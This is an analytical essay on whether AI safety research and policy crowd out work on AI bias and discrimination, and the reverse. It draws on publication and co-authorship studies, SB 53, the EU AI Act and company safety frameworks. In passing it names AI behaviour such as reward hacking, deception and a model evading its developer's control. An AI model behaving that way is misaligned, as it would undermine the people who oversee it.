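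Ethics research seems to have kept growing even as safety research overtook it. The ten conferences together published nearly three times as many papers in 2025 (20,160) as in 2020 (6,946). The shares imply that the number of safety papers rose from about 35 to about 1,290. Papers at the specialist ethics conferences in the study rose from 138 to 459, or from 2.0% to 2.3% of the total. This is only a rough measure of ethics research, because those conferences also publish some safety papers and the other conferences publish some ethics papers. Still, it suggests that ethics research grew about as fast as AI research in general.

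Ethics research might have grown faster without the interest in advanced AI. A student who would have studied biased software in 2020 may now study deceptive agents, and the switch would not appear in the counts.

Silva and Oduro worry more about the meaning of "safety" than about the number of ethics papers. They fear that the safety field's methods will become the standard way to evaluate AI, although the field rarely studies racism. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race, and none made it a central topic. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

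These differences partly result from the method, which put each paper in only one category and classed discrimination under ethics. But a paper about preventing misuse could still examine, for instance, whether a safety filter wrongly blocks messages in African American English more often. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in terms of safety.

### Two separate fields

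Roytburg and Miller examined which researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and searched them for 114 safety terms, such as "loss of control" and "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, which they took from surveys of subjects such as fairness and accountability. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both.

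The two fields were thus almost equal in size over the whole period, though safety could have been larger by the end. Roytburg and Miller also included no papers from the 2025 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, two of the biggest in the field.

The researchers found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. They also measured the distance between the fields by counting the steps from one author to another through shared co-authors. Within five steps, they could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the field labels at random. The fields are therefore somewhat further apart than chance would explain.

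The links between safety and ethics research also depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller treat this as a sign of fragility, but the figure was still 52.9% with random labels. So most of the concentration comes from how these researchers collaborate in general, not from the division between safety and ethics. About half of authors with at least two papers (51%) had used terms from both lists, so the two groups are not fully separate.

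The separation between the two fields doesn't show that one grew at the other's expense. The safety field may have recruited newcomers and people from other areas of machine learning, but the study didn't follow individual careers, so it can't tell us. The two fields could also compete for the same grants even if their members never meet, and paper counts and co-authorship data wouldn't show that.

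If researchers' time is the scarce resource, safety and ethics compete less with each other than with the rest of AI research. Together they made up only about 6% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller collected. Someone who wants more fairness research could try to recruit the people who wrote the other 94%, much of which is meant to make AI more capable.

Work in one field can also help the other, especially if poor proxies cause some of the harms in both. Roytburg and Miller suggest, for example, that auditors could look for bias using methods that safety researchers developed for examining a model's internal workings.

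Open hostility between the fields is rare in research papers and much more visible in open letters and interviews. In their later study of 3,555 safety and ethics papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified only 32 as attempts to discredit the other side, and ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to be among them. Another 59 were attempts to find common ground.

### Policy

Official documents give the distraction claim more support. Roytburg and Miller criticised the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* for largely neglecting bias, and the 2026 edition leaves bias and privacy to other bodies.

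The new edition leaves out fairness and privacy but still covers other present harms. Bengio and colleagues limit it to "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose AI, and say that some of these are already causing documented harm. Alongside biological weapons and loss of control, it covers criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, unreliable systems and effects on jobs. Whether the omission matters depends partly on the other bodies that are supposed to cover fairness and privacy. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but governments could neglect those subjects if they read the safety report and ignore the other bodies' work.

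California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is a clearer example of a narrow focus. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as a model that helps with biological weapons, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. A biased hiring tool would fall outside this definition even if it rejected a very large number of applicants.

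Two days after Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks from AI, new state rules on discrimination by automated hiring systems took effect. A different body, the state's Civil Rights Council, had written them. A narrow safety law therefore does not by itself show that legislators have neglected other harms.

The European Union's AI Act is better evidence, because its text changed during the period when concern about advanced AI increased. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal concentrated on particular uses of AI, with strict requirements for systems that screen job applicants or judge creditworthiness, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The final law of 2024 kept the requirements for hiring and credit, and also required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". In this law, attention to powerful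 models did not replace attention to discrimination.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring, although the duties for general-purpose models had already begun to apply that August. The Commission said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and it also wanted to reduce the burden on business. While the delay may look like a case of mass harm displacing attention to present harm, opposition to regulation is a more likely cause than fear of extinction.

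President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 because he thought it held back American AI companies. Federal attention to present harms and mass harms therefore fell together, rather than one gaining what the other lost.

AI companies' own rules fit the distraction claim better. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that specify which dangerous abilities would require them to add protections or stop. According to Silva, these concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most contain no trigger for racial or other discrimination. The two exceptions in the study were Nvidia's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and refers such cases to an ethics committee, and that of the Canadian company Cohere, which covers discriminatory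 results in ordinary use.

Companies can still test for bias outside their frameworks, but the frameworks influence which tests they build and which research they fund, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs. If officials and the public treat compliance with a framework as proof that a model is safe, discrimination could get less attention even if no one decided that it matters less. This version of the distraction claim, which concerns how institutions define safety rather than what individuals worry about, is the most plausible.

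A developer could add discrimination to its framework, as Nvidia did, or legislators could require separate bias tests, and neither would require anyone to stop preparing for catastrophes. The more cynical version of the claim, that companies promote fear of extinction to hide present harms, has weaker support. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

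### Do present harms crowd out preparation for catastrophe?

People who worry about mass harm sometimes suggest that present harms get too much attention. Silva quotes two examples from 2023. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton said that the possibility of AI replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Both men were comparing how serious the dangers are. Neither remark goes as far as the reverse of the distraction claim, which is that concern about present harms takes away attention that society needs to prevent a catastrophe.

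Price supports part of this reverse claim by arguing that society should accept false alarms about extinction, much as hospital emergency room staff accept them about heart attacks. Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude safety standard, with roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. Price calls Nature's dismissal of the subject "little short of reckless" because many AI researchers give far higher probabilities of catastrophe than that.

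This is a good reason to devote some effort to preventing a catastrophe, but it doesn't show how much effort to devote, or that the effort has to be taken away from work on present harms. Price does not think it should be, and argues that regulators need to deal with both present harms and the risk of catastrophe.

The headline experiments provide little evidence for or against the reverse claim, that concern about present harm displaces attention to mass harm. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about immediate risks, but the article reports effect sizes only for the extinction headlines. Participants considered existential harms less likely than immediate ones, but they may have found extinction hard to believe for reasons unrelated to their concern about immediate harms.

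The publication figures are evidence against the reverse claim, that concern about present harm displaces attention to mass harm. Safety's share of conference papers grew about thirteenfold in five years while ethics research was also growing. The claim would have been easier to defend in 2020, when safety made up 0.5% of the papers in Silva's study and the specialist ethics conferences alone published 2.0%. Even then, most AI researchers were working on neither safety nor ethics.

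Some policy documents neglect mass harm. Roytburg and Miller note that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, an influential international guideline, does not engage with long-term catastrophic risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords went further, saying that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. These issues included cyberattacks, disinformation and child abuse material, but the Lords accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

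By the time of the Lords' warning, the British government had hosted an international summit on the risks of advanced AI, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and set up an institute to test the most capable models. Policymakers who followed the warning too strictly could have neglected preparations for a catastrophe. The warning shows that some legislators wanted to put present harms first, but it doesn't show that this stopped the government from preparing for worse ones.
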